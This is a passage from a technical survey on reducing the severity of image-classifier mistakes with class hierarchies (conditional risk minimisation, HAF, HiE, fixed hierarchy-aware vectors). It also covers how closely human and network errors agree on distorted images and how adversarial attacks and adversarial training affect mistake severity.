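The top answers barely changed. On iNaturalist-19, the number of mistakes rose from 14,846 to about 14,872, while their total height fell by about 2%. On CIFAR-100, the rule made four fewer mistakes. If the network's probabilities were exact, the rule could have improved accuracy only through luck in the choice of test images, but real networks' probabilities aren't exact.

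The rule made the worst mistakes, those where even the broadest group is wrong, slightly rarer. They fell from 2.88% to 2.73% of images on CIFAR-100, from 2.48% to 2.38% on iNaturalist-19 and from 1.93% to 1.79% on tieredImageNet-H. For every 10,000 images in tieredImageNet-H, the rule removed 14 of these mistakes but raised the total number of mistakes by 7. Hierarchical cross-entropy with α = 0.6 removed 25 but raised the total by 390. The decision rule is clearly the better trade-off, but more than nine in ten of the worst mistakes remain.

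Combining the rule with networks trained on very soft labels works badly. With tree-based soft labels at β = 4, it raised error on tieredImageNet-H from 38.99% to 82.72% and severity from 6.60 to 7.54. Garg and colleagues think this is because these networks' probabilities are very flat. An answer's expected distance from the true label then depends less on the picture than on how many labels are nearby in the tree. If all labels had equal probability, the rule would give every picture the same label, the one with the smallest average distance to the others. On CIFAR-100, which has only 100 classes, the same combination raised error by 0.6 points.

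### What happens to the runners-up

The rule can also rank all the labels by expected cost. This is where it makes the largest difference, because the theorem protects only the top answer. Take the small tree of animals and vehicles used earlier to explain LCA height, and suppose a network gives a picture 0.90 for dog, 0.06 for airplane, 0.03 for wolf and 0.01 for lion:

| Label | Rank by probability | Expected cost | Rank by expected cost |
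|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.23 | 1 |
| airplane | 2 | 2.82 | 5 |
| wolf | 3 | 1.10 | 2 |
| lion | 4 | 2.04 | 3 |

"House cat" comes fourth, with an expected cost of 2.05, even though its probability is zero. If the picture does show a dog, the distance at 3 falls from 1.33 to 1. But the new order gives little information about the picture, because once the network is confident in one label, the runners-up are mostly that label's neighbours in the tree.

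When Karthik and colleagues applied the rule with the shuffled tree, distance at k again fell drastically, which supports this reading. A list of labels that are close together in a random tree makes no sense to a person, so a low distance at k doesn't show that the runners-up are more reasonable. The distance may be low only because the same tree both produced and scored the ranking.

The real tree does group labels in a way that means something to people, so related runners-up can be useful because an approximately right label can be enough to act on. Karthik and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that sees a pole as a thin white band. They prefer the list "pole, lamppost, tree" to "pole, person, building". All three objects on the first list are fixed obstacles, so the car could plan for any of them in much the same way, whereas a person might step into the road. Related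 labels also help in image search, where someone looking for dogs will probably tolerate wolves better than airplanes.

Ranking by expected cost can push the correct label off the list, which is a problem for a user who wants to find that exact label. With exact probabilities, the five most probable labels are the five most likely to include the correct one. In the example, there is a 6% chance that the picture shows an airplane, but ranking by expected cost moves that label out of the first four. Karthik and colleagues write that their method retains top-k accuracy, but they report accuracy only for the top answer in their experiments.

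Related runners-up can also hide a sign that the top label is wrong. If a network confidently labels a dog as an airplane, the new list might continue with "helicopter", "bus" and "truck", even if "dog" was the second most probable label. All the labels would then be wrong in the same way, and the user would have less reason to doubt them.

Changing only the decision rule lets engineers adjust the costs after training. They could use one table of costs for city streets and another for motorways with the same network, although costs based on a tree would never change a label whose probability is above 0.5. Bertinetto and colleagues found that networks learn poorly from a tree that doesn't match what things look like. The decision rule avoids this problem because it doesn't affect the features the network learns.

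### Smaller gains with newer networks

*To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025) compares decision rules on nine ready-made ImageNet networks, using the images of tieredImageNet-H. Its measure of severity is the number of steps along the tree from the predicted to the correct label, averaged over all images, including those the network gets right:

| Network | Most probable label | Lowest expected LCA height |
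|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2.54 | 2.40 |
| VGG-11 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.59 | 1.54 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| Inception v3 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Swin V2 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The rule helps the weaker networks most and slightly harms the three strongest. This may be partly because it minimises LCA height, which isn't quite the same as the number of steps. But the paper also derives the best possible rule for the number of steps, which can answer with a broader category as well as a single label. Even that rule scored slightly worse than choosing the most probable label on ConvNeXt (0.83 against 0.81) and EfficientNetV2 (0.74 against 0.73). If the probabilities were exact, this could happen only through chance in the choice of test images, so these two networks' probabilities are probably inaccurate.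 The paper leaves better estimates to future work.

The study also includes a simpler rule that starts at the top of the tree and follows the most probable branch at each fork. This rule can lose a lot of accuracy for little benefit. If "rose" has a probability of 0.49, "bus" 0.26 and "car" 0.25, the top-down rule answers "bus", because the vehicles have a combined probability of 0.51. Conditional risk minimisation chooses "rose", whose risk is 1.02 compared with 1.23 for "bus". On tieredImageNet-H, the top-down rule did worse than choosing the most probable label for all nine ready-made networks and for the six that the researchers fine-tuned.

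The choice of rule matters more when the pictures are hard to recognise. The researchers blurred the test images and scored the answers with measures that give partial credit for a correct broader category. The more they blurred the images, the further the common rules fell behind the optimal ones. Blurring spreads the probability over more labels, so fewer images have a label with a probability above 0.5, and the rules can disagree on more images.

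## Adding coarse categories to a fine-grained classifier

Conditional risk minimisation only reinterprets the probabilities a network already produces. Two later methods use broader categories to improve the probabilities themselves. Hierarchy Aware Features (HAF) trains one network to classify at every level of the tree. Hierarchical Ensembles (HiE) combines an ordinary network with a second one that predicts only broad categories.

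On iNaturalist-19, HAF and HiE both made mistakes milder without lowering top-1 accuracy, and HiE raised accuracy by about a point. On tieredImageNet-H, HAF helped very little, and HiE helped less than it had on iNaturalist-19. It is unclear how much of HiE's gain comes from the hierarchy, since adding any second network might have helped.

### Why coarse labels can hurt

The obvious way to teach a network about broad categories is to give it one output layer per level of the category tree and train them all with cross-entropy. The extra labels require no new annotation, since every dog is also a canine and an animal. But this can make the network worse at the finest level. Chang, Pang and colleagues (2020) found this in *Your "Flamingo" is My "Bird"*, when they trained a network on bird photographs to name each bird's order and its family, which is the finer category, and varied how much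 each task counted. Giving families more weight improved the network's performance on orders, but giving orders more weight made it worse at families.

They argue that telling similar birds apart forces a network to use small local details, which also help it recognise broader groups. A network that only has to recognise ducks can rely on their outline and ignore the markings that distinguish one kind of duck from another.

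They then compared three ways of predicting all the ranks, averaging three runs:

| Set-up | Order | Family | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, shared features | 95.38% | 87.70% | 74.24% |
| Three separate networks | 95.13% | 89.70% | 78.31% |
| One network, divided features | 96.37% | 90.39% | 77.95% |

Sharing features lowered accuracy on species by 4 points. Conflict between the tasks may not be the only cause, since three networks also have more capacity than one. But the last row suggests that this conflict is the main cause. In that setup, each rank has its own part of the feature vector. The classifiers for broad ranks can also use the parts for finer ranks, but their training can't change those parts.

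This remedy works less well on trees with more levels. Garg and colleagues retested it with 600 features. On tieredImageNet-H, which has twelve levels, this leaves about 50 features to distinguish the 608 classes at the finest level, and error was 33.46%, compared with 30.60% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, which has five levels, error was slightly lower than with ordinary training (21.94% against 22.27%).

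### The four loss terms of HAF

Garg and colleagues wanted all levels to share the same features without this damage. Their method, HAF, has a classifier for each level and is trained on the sum of four loss terms.

1. **Fine cross-entropy.** The finest classifier learns from the ordinary labels in the usual way.

2. **Consistency.** Each coarser classifier learns to match the summed probabilities of the classifier one level below it. If the fine classifier gives 0.6 to dog, 0.2 to wolf, 0.1 to lion and 0.1 to airplane, the target for the next level is 0.8 canine, 0.1 feline and 0.1 aircraft. The loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the prediction $p$ and the target $\hat p$,

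$$\mathrm{JS}(p, \hat p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + \hat p)$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two agree.

3. **Margin.** For two images from different coarse categories, the loss is $\max(0,\, 3 - \mathrm{JS})$, where JS now compares the coarse predictions for the two images. The formula suggests that the loss stops once the predictions are far enough apart. But the Jensen-Shannon divergence can never exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so this term keeps pushing every such pair apart throughout training.

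4. **Geometric consistency.** Each classifier has a vector for every category and scores an image by how well its features line up with that vector. This term aligns the vector for "canine" with the sum of the vectors for "dog" and "wolf", rescaled to length 1.

The consistency term distinguishes HAF from ordinary training with hard labels at every level. Training the coarse classifier on the hard label "canine" would favor any feature that separates canines from other animals, a pressure that Chang and colleagues found harmful. In HAF, the target is the finer classifier's summed probabilities, so the coarse classifier only has to agree with the finer one, even when the finer one is uncertain. These targets add no information about the true coarse category, so only the margin term uses coarse labels directly.

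Garg and colleagues say that training with cross-entropy at every level lowered fine accuracy in their initial experiments, but they give no figures. Jain, Karthik and Gandhi (2023) later ran a similar test in *Test-Time Amendment with a Coarse Classifier for Fine-Grained Classification*. They summed the fine probabilities within each parent category and trained the totals to match the true coarse labels. Error rose by 1.2 points on iNaturalist-19 and 2.2 points on tieredImageNet-H.

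### What HAF achieved

Each cell gives the figure for ordinary cross-entropy first, then the one for HAF. The last column gives the share of images for which even the broadest group is wrong.

| Dataset | Top-1 error | Mean severity | Distance at 5 | Broadest group wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 22.27% → 22.27% | 2.35 → 2.24 | 2.24 → 1.41 | 2.88% → 2.29% |
| iNaturalist-19 | 36.44% → 36.40% | 2.39 → 2.28 | 1.97 → 1.62 | 2.48% → 2.01% |
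| tieredImageNet-H | 30.60% → 30.50% | 7.05 → 7.03 | 5.67 → 5.62 | 1.93% → 1.89% |

On CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist-19, the number of mistakes stayed almost the same, so the lower severity can't come from extra mild mistakes. The worst mistakes fell by about 20%, compared with only about 5% for conditional risk minimisation.

HAF made almost no difference on tieredImageNet-H. Garg and colleagues point out that most classes in this tree have no other class within a height of 1, so even the mildest possible mistake gets a high score and averages change little. That can't be the whole explanation, because conditional risk minimisation lowered severity to 6.99 on the same tree with almost no change in error.

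They also trained networks with some of the terms left out:

| Terms added to cross-entropy | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 severity | iNaturalist-19 error | iNaturalist-19 severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 22.11% | 2.37 | 36.48% | 2.39 |
| consistency | 22.70% | 2.36 | 36.23% | 2.34 |
| consistency and margin | 22.35% | 2.32 | 36.60% | 2.32 |
| consistency and geometric | 22.12% | 2.24 | 36.34% | 2.31 |
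| all three | 22.25% | 2.22 | 36.47% | 2.27 |

On CIFAR-100, the geometric term accounts for most of the drop in severity. The consistency term mainly improves the guesses ranked below the first, and on its own it lowers distance at 5 from 2.24 to 1.61. Garg and colleagues conclude that every term matters, but the margin term's contribution to the full method on CIFAR-100 (2.24 to 2.22) is about the size of the variation between runs.

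Liang and Davis (2023) retested HAF in *Inducing Neural Collapse to a Fixed Hierarchy-Aware Frame for Reducing Mistake Severity*, using larger networks on iNaturalist-19 and tieredImageNet-H. The results held up on all three original datasets. On iNaturalist-19, for example, severity fell from 2.22 to 2.13 and accuracy from 70.68% to 70.57%. But on FGVC-Aircraft, a dataset of 100 aircraft models with only 3,334 training images, accuracy fell from 79.18% to 73.23% and severity rose from 2.12 to 2.48. HAF also lost about 4 points of accuracy on tieredImageNet-H when Liang and Davis changed the network's last layers. HAF may therefore reduce accuracy on a new dataset or network.

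### Multiplying by a second network's probabilities

HiE avoids the conflict between fine and coarse training by using two networks. One learns the fine labels and the other learns only their parent categories, both with ordinary cross-entropy. If $q_i$ is the first network's probability for label $i$ and $r_{\text{parent}(i)}$ is the second network's probability for its parent, the new score is

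$$s_i = \frac{q_i \, r_{\text{parent}(i)}}{\sum_j q_j \, r_{\text{parent}(j)}}$$

Take the picture from the last section, which might show a flower or a vehicle, and suppose the second network gives "flower" 0.35 and "vehicle" 0.65:

| Label | Fine probability | Parent's probability | Product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | 0.27 |
| tulip | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
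| bus | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.195 | 0.37 |
| car | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.182 | 0.35 |

The answer is "bus", as it was under conditional risk minimisation, but HiE also uses a second network's predictions for the picture, so it can correct a confident mistake by the first. Suppose the first network gives a picture of a dog a probability of 0.95 for "airplane" and 0.04 for "dog", while the second gives 0.02 for "aircraft" and 0.97 for "canine". The products are 0.019 and 0.039, so HiE changes the answer to "dog", a correction that conditional risk minimisation with tree distances could never make.

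### What the theorem guarantees

Jain and colleagues prove that if the second network ranks the correct parent category first, the correct label's score is at least as high as its original probability. The denominator in the formula is a weighted average of the second network's probabilities, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. If the largest belongs to the correct parent, the correct label's original probability is multiplied by at least 1. Under the same condition, a correct answer from the first network also stays in first place, because its original probability and its parent's probability are both the largest.

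They describe this as a guarantee that the fine predictions improve, but a higher score doesn't always produce the right answer. If the picture in the table shows a car, the score for "car" rises from 0.28 to 0.35, but the answer is still "bus". Labels with the same parent always keep their order, so HiE can't correct a confusion between two of them. It can only turn a distant mistake into a closer one or, if the right label already has the highest score in its group, into a correct answer.

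The theorem also doesn't cover pictures where the second network's top category is wrong. If the picture shows a rose, HiE has replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Whether accuracy rises overall depends on how often each case occurs.

### Does the hierarchy help, or just the second network?

Jain and colleagues tested HiE with pairs of ResNet-18 networks. The second network in each pair was trained on 72 genera for iNaturalist-19 and 201 parent categories for tieredImageNet-H. They also included two single-network controls. One is the network trained on both fine and coarse labels. The other applies the HiE formula to an ordinary network, using sums of its own fine probabilities in place of a second network's output.

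| Dataset | Method | Top-1 error | Mean severity | Distance at 1 | Distance at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist-19 | ordinary network | 36.44% | 2.39 | 0.87 | 1.97 |
| | trained on both levels | 37.63% | 2.37 | 0.89 | 1.86 |
| | formula with its own sums | 36.36% | 2.36 | 0.86 | 1.44 |
| | HiE | 35.33% | 2.15 | 0.76 | 1.33 |
| tieredImageNet-H | ordinary network | 30.64% | 7.07 | 2.17 | 5.70 |
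| | trained on both levels | 32.87% | 7.13 | 2.35 | 5.70 |
| | formula with its own sums | 30.78% | 7.05 | 2.19 | 5.35 |
| | HiE | 29.81% | 6.95 | 2.07 | 5.30 |

HiE reduced both the number of mistakes and their average height. Their total height dropped by about 13% on iNaturalist-19 and 4% on tieredImageNet-H.

In the controls, the top answer improves only with a second network, but the runners-up get most of their improvement when the formula uses the first network's own sums. As with conditional risk minimisation, much of that improvement is just a reordering of the list by category.

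The paper has no control with a second fine-grained network. Combining two separately trained networks usually raises accuracy even when both learn the same labels, so the combination alone might explain the one-point gain. The best test would be to train a second network on species, add up its probabilities for each genus and use the sums in the formula. If HiE still did better, the difference would be due to training on coarse labels.

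Results for other architectures suggest that the hierarchy contributes to the milder mistakes. More accurate networks make milder mistakes even without the hierarchy. On iNaturalist-19, an ordinary ResNet-18 has an accuracy of 63.63% and a severity of 2.39, and a ResNet-101 has 70.86% and 2.14. At that rate, one extra point of accuracy would lower severity by about 0.04. HiE lowered it by 0.24, which is hard to explain by better accuracy alone. Across all nine architectures tested, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.4 points and severity fell by 0.18 to 0.30.

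But a larger network may be a better use of the computation. A ResNet-50 has about as many weights as two ResNet-18s, and by itself it reached 69.48% accuracy, compared with 64.65% for HiE with two ResNet-18s. Its mean severity was slightly higher (2.23 against 2.15), but it made so many fewer mistakes that its distance at 1 was lower (0.68 against 0.76).

Adding more levels helped little. With a third network for the next level up, accuracy rose from 64.65% to 64.72% and severity fell from 2.15 to 2.09. Using all seven levels was slightly worse than using three. The top three levels have only 3, 4 and 9 categories, so they do little to narrow down the species.

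HiE helped most when the coarse network had seen many more labelled images than the fine one. In one experiment, Jain and colleagues kept the genus labels for all training images but only ten species labels per species. HiE raised accuracy from 24.79% to 33.33% and lowered severity from 3.12 to 1.82. Training a single network on both kinds of label gave 51.36% accuracy, and adding HiE raised that to 54.92%. So coarse training doesn't always hurt fine accuracy. When most images have no species label, the new information from their genus labels seems to outweigh the conflict between the tasks.

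A later comparison by Lu and colleagues only partly confirms the gain in accuracy. On iNaturalist-19, HiE reached 71.43% accuracy and a severity of 2.04, compared with 70.57% and 2.13 for HAF. On tieredImageNet-H, HiE reached 72.78% accuracy and HAF 73.52%. Liang and Davis report the same HAF figures, and their cross-entropy networks reached 70.68% on iNaturalist-19 and 73.63% on tieredImageNet-H. If the experiments are comparable, HiE was 0.75 points more accurate than cross-entropy on iNaturalist-19 and 0.85 points less accurate on tieredImageNet-H, though its mistakes on tieredImageNet-H were slightly less severe (6.85 against 6.94).

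### Fixing the class vectors in advance

Liang and Davis's own method builds the hierarchy into the last layer of a single network. That layer has one vector per label, and training normally adjusts these vectors along with the rest of the network. Late in training they tend towards equal spacing, part of a pattern called neural collapse, so "wolf" ends up about as far from "dog" as "airplane" is. Equal spacing leaves out the hierarchy, but Liang and Davis overstate its effect when they argue that mistakes are then mainly random. Their ordinary network's severity of 2.22 on a seven-level tree is much too low for random mistakes.

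They calculate vectors whose angles match the tree and freeze them before training. The cosine of the angle between the vectors for labels $i$ and $j$ is

$$S_{ij} = (1 - s_{\min})\, e^{-\gamma d_{ij}/d_{\max}} + s_{\min}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the LCA height and $d_{\max}$ is the height of the tree. The number $\gamma$ controls how quickly similarity falls, and $s_{\min}$ is a lower limit chosen so that vectors with these angles exist. In the small tree of animals and vehicles, with $\gamma = 2$ and $s_{\min} = 0$, the cosine with "dog" is 0.51 for "wolf", 0.26 for "lion" and 0.14 for "airplane". An extra loss term pulls each image's features towards the direction of its correct label.

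Unlike tree-based soft labels, this doesn't limit the network's confidence. The raw scores grow with the length of the feature vector, so the network can still give the correct label a probability near 1 while the angles keep related labels close together. This may be why accuracy doesn't suffer. Liang and Davis trained each network five times:

| Dataset | Accuracy, cross-entropy → fixed vectors | Severity, cross-entropy → fixed vectors |
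|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 79.18% → 80.49% | 2.12 → 2.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.65% → 77.71% | 2.34 → 2.21 |
| iNaturalist-19 | 70.68% → 70.89% | 2.22 → 2.04 |
| tieredImageNet-H | 73.63% → 74.00% | 6.94 → 6.89 |

The gains in accuracy are mostly within or close to the margins of error, but accuracy didn't fall on any dataset. The tieredImageNet-H result is more trustworthy than earlier ones because Liang and Davis started from weights trained on a different image collection, so the network hadn't seen the test images. The extra loss term reduces severity more than freezing the vectors does. On iNaturalist-19, freezing the vectors lowered severity from 2.26 to 2.19 with the same final layers, and the extra term lowered it to 2.04.

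*Hier-COS* represents classes with combinations of orthogonal subspaces. It reports further accuracy gains over Liang and Davis's method: 1.2 points on FGVC-Aircraft, 0.26 on CIFAR-100 and 0.68 on iNaturalist-19.

Other recent studies report milder mistakes at equal accuracy. On FGVC-Aircraft, *H²EDL* finds that in 46.2% of its method's mistakes the predicted aircraft is still from the correct manufacturer, compared with 38.9% for ordinary cross-entropy. In *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification*, which used a small test set, the network trained on all taxonomic ranks assigned only 3 images to the wrong order, compared with 18 for the equally accurate network trained only on species.

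Some of the newer work aims mainly at higher accuracy. *When Labels Have Structure*, the 2026 comparison of losses on NABirds, proposes a loss that redistributes probability to the broader categories above each label. Combined with label smoothing, this loss was the most accurate of eight methods on four of six architectures. Without label smoothing, the loss still beat cross-entropy, so smoothing alone doesn't seem to explain the gain.

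## Comparing model and human errors on distorted and attacked images

A mistake's class-hierarchy score depends only on the correct and predicted labels, so a network can score well and still fail on images no person would get wrong. Testing whether its errors are human-like requires comparing its answers with people's on each image.

People make few errors on clear photographs, so researchers mostly compare human and model errors on blurred, noisy or otherwise distorted ones. On these images, people's errors agree more with other people's than with those of almost any network, and higher accuracy doesn't reliably make a network's errors more human-like. Researchers have also studied attacked images, which are altered on purpose to fool a network. In a small experiment, people found a specially trained network's errors on attacked images more reasonable. Another study found that training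 on attacked images made mistakes worse unless ordinary training followed.

### Failing on the same images

Two observers who each get most images right will agree on most images even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare raters. If the two observers have accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$ and their errors are unrelated, the share of images that both get right or both get wrong should be

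$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1 - p_i)(1 - p_j)$$

Error consistency compares this with the share actually observed:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, and 1 means that both observers fail on exactly the same images. Suppose a person and a network classify the same 100 pictures:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
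|---|---|---|
| Person right | 62 | 18 |
| Person wrong | 8 | 12 |

The person is right 80% of the time and the network 70%, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. They agree on 74% of the pictures, which gives an error consistency of (0.74 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or about 0.32.

Error consistency between these two observers could never reach 1, because the network makes ten more errors than the person. Even if the network failed on all 20 pictures that the person got wrong, the score would be only 0.74. The formula corrects for chance agreement, but a difference in accuracy still limits the score.

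### Giving the same wrong answer

Error consistency ignores which wrong label each observer gives. If a person calls a blurred dog a wolf and a network calls it an airplane, the image counts as an agreement. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore also measure misclassification agreement, which compares the labels two observers choose for the images they both get wrong, with the same correction for chance agreement.

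In the example, both observers are wrong on 12 pictures. Suppose these all show dogs, and each observer answers "wolf", "cat" and "bear" four times each. By chance, they would give the same answer on a third of the pictures. If they give the same answer on eight of the twelve, misclassification agreement is (0.67 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.5.

This measure comes closer to what a user would notice, since a wrong label that other people also chose is unlikely to seem absurd. But it leaves out how often the network is wrong when people are right, so both numbers are needed.

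### Early comparisons

The 2020 study compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then picked one of 16 categories. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, error consistency averaged 0.33 between people but was 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was also 0.07 between people and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, whose errors were very similar to ResNet-50's (0.71).

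More accurate networks did not clearly make more human-like errors. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to make more human-like errors on silhouettes but less human-like errors on ordinary photographs, though only two people had classified the photographs. They found no relationship on line drawings or the shape-and-texture pictures.

A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) published a larger study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of distorted images and tested 52 models. The best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most sets. On the five sets where people were more robust (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, shape-and-texture pictures and blurred images), a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency with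 people. On the other twelve, where models exceeded human accuracy, the more robust models were no more human-like.

The limit on error consistency probably explains part of this pattern. If people get 80% of the images right, the highest possible score is 0.19 for a network with 30% accuracy and 0.74 for one with 70%. For a network with 95% accuracy it is only 0.35, because the network makes too few errors to share all of theirs. The limit therefore rises as a network approaches human accuracy and falls as the network surpasses it. A higher score is no reason to prefer the less accurate network, since users gain nothing from extra mistakes that happen to resemble human ones.

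The training images also seem to matter more than the network's design. On line drawings, the error consistency between two different architectures trained on ImageNet was 0.68. It was only 0.10 between two ResNet-50 networks when one of them had been trained on ImageNet pictures redrawn in the styles of paintings. The difference was much smaller on silhouettes (0.71 against 0.67).

The people in these experiments saw each image only briefly, followed by a patterned mask to limit further processing. Their errors are the kind people make at a glance, and might surprise someone with unlimited time to study the picture.

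### Putting distortions on a common scale

Blur and loss of contrast have no common unit, so the severity of their settings is hard to compare. Earlier comparisons averaged over all settings, which mixed nearly clear pictures with pictures that nobody can recognise. Xu and colleagues reanalysed 14 of the 17 sets in the 2021 data and ordered the distortions by how much they reduced human accuracy.

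They first converted each person's accuracy $a$ to $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which spreads out the values near 100%. The score for a distortion at a given strength is then

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar l_{\text{distorted}} - \bar l_{\text{clear}}}{s_{\text{clear}}}$$

where $\bar l$ is the average converted accuracy and $s_{\text{clear}}$ is its standard deviation between people on undistorted images. On those images, the average was about 2.14, or 89% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If a distortion lowered everyone's accuracy to 70%, its score would be (0.85 − 2.14)/0.28, or about −4.6. Pure guessing among 16 categories would score about −17.

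Xu and colleagues used a clustering method to divide the scores into four ranges, which they called reference, near, far and extreme. In the reference range, people do about as well as on clear images. In the extreme range, which included 11 of the 65 combinations of distortion and strength, people do no better than guessing. The researchers left these 11 combinations out when they ranked the models, since errors on an unrecognisable picture don't show how anyone recognises objects.

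The difficulty scale seems to reflect a real pattern in people's errors. Xu and colleagues compared which categories people confused under each condition and found that difficulty predicted similar confusions much better than the kind of distortion did. Conditions in the same difficulty range were closer to each other than to the rest by 0.60 standard deviations. For conditions with the same kind of distortion, the difference was 0.16.

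### How far people agree with each other

Agreement between people is a reasonable target for models. In the near range, people mostly failed on the same images, and this overlap was similar for every distortion. For reduced contrast and for images with only fine detail left, their error consistency rose slightly as accuracy fell. They also often gave the same wrong label. Xu and colleagues suggest that a mild distortion can act as a "false lead", which hides the true category and points many people to the same wrong one.

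In the far range, people still agreed to some extent on which images were hard, but less on what the images showed. Misclassification agreement fell faster than error consistency. This was clearest at low contrast, where people agreed strongly on which images they could recognise but hardly at all on the wrong labels. A network then has no single human mistake to imitate, and many wrong answers might seem equally reasonable.

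### Which models come closest to people

Xu and colleagues tested 31 models from three families: convolutional networks; vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let every patch use information from all the others; and vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. For each condition, they averaged a model's error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same average computed between people.

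| Range | Agreement between people | Families, closest to people first |
|---|---|---|
| near | high, on both images and wrong labels | vision-language models and convolutional networks, then vision transformers |
| far | lower, especially on wrong labels | vision-language models and vision transformers, then convolutional networks |

No model's overall score came close to the human score. In the near range, though, several models came close to people on misclassification agreement alone. When one of these models and a person both misclassified an image, they gave the same wrong label nearly as often as two people would.

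Convolutional networks' error consistency with people changed the most between mild and severe distortion, falling almost to zero under heavy blur or noise. Xu and colleagues suggest that these networks rely more on texture than vision transformers do, and that severe distortion destroys texture while mild distortion leaves it partly intact.

The vision transformers are the best evidence that a more accurate model can make less human-like errors. They were typically more accurate than the convolutional networks on clear images, but their errors were the least human-like in the near range. The limit on error consistency may explain some of this, because a model that outperforms people has fewer errors to share with them. It can't explain low misclassification agreement, which is measured only on images that both the model and people get wrong.

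The ranking of families is less certain than the finding that people agree with each other more than with models. Vision-language models usually learn from far more images than the others, and the 2021 study found that large training sets made errors more human-like in many cases. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of architecture and training. They also count EfficientNet as a vision transformer, although it is a convolutional network.

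The ranking also uses only one strength of each distortion in each range, and the choice of strength can affect the result. Across all strengths, people's error consistency dropped sharply in the far range for random noise and more gradually for images reduced to fine detail. At the chosen strengths, consistency barely changed for noise and fell by one of the largest amounts for fine detail. With only four people per condition, some of these differences may be due to chance.

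### Attacks that change what the picture shows

An attacker can alter a picture so that a network gives it a label the attacker chose. With an ordinary network, the changes often look like meaningless specks, and the new label seems absurd. If a network responded less to small changes, the attacker would have to alter the picture more, perhaps until it resembled the thing the new label names.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tried to produce such networks with gradient regularisation. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels measures how strongly the loss reacts to a tiny change in each pixel. Training adds a penalty for large gradients:

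$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y) \right\rVert^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the network less sensitive. The experiment with people used a variant that penalises changes in the network's certainty, whatever the correct label is.

Eleven people each saw 30 altered images of digits, either handwritten (MNIST) or photographed on houses (SVHN). Each image had caused its network to output the attacker's chosen label. Without knowing the original digit, participants entered the two most plausible digits for each image, or none if no digit seemed plausible. The comparison also included defensive distillation, another proposed defense.

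| Network | MNIST: person fooled | MNIST: mistake reasonable | SVHN: person fooled | SVHN: mistake reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 2.0% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| defensive distillation | 0.0% | 23.5% | 1.7% | 25.4% |
| gradient regularisation | 16.4% | 41.8% | 46.3% | 81.5% |

"Person fooled" means that the participant found the attacker's label most plausible. Gradient regularisation raised the share of reasonable mistakes by 16 percentage points on MNIST and 18 on SVHN. Participants also described many of the digits altered to attack the regularised networks as fairly convincing, and said that random-looking noise seemed to fool the other networks.

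The evidence is suggestive at best. Each percentage comes from only about 55 answers, and the p-values for the difference from the ordinary network were 0.07 and 0.08, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The study also counted a mistake as reasonable when the participant couldn't recognise any digit, so an attack that made the digit unrecognisable would have improved the score.

These ratings also cover only mistakes on altered images, while most users will meet unaltered ones. The mistakes became more reasonable because the attack changed the pictures more, so a 1 might really have come to look like a 7.

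### Training on attacks towards similar classes

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which attacks each training image and teaches the network to give the correct label anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert < \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x + \delta), y)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, $\epsilon$ limits its size and $\theta$ is the network's weights. In *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022) adapted this method to make mistakes milder. Their attacks pushed each image towards one of the five classes closest to the true one in WordNet, so a dog might become slightly more like a wolf.

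A ResNet-50 was trained on CIFAR-100 in several ways. The severity of each version's mistakes was measured, leaving out correct answers, by the WordNet similarity between the wrong and correct labels and by the share of wrong labels that fell in the correct broad group. The two measures showed almost identical trends. On clean images, the ordinary network made the mildest mistakes. The network with standard adversarial training made considerably worse mistakes, even on strongly attacked images.

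Aiming the attacks at similar classes didn't help by itself, whether the changes to the image were small or large. This may be partly because the network still learned to give the original label. Teaching it to answer "dog" when a dog looks somewhat like a wolf should discourage it from confusing the two, which is a mistake people would excuse. Another version split each attacked image's label equally between the original and target classes, much like a soft label. This helped slightly, but the ordinary network was still better.

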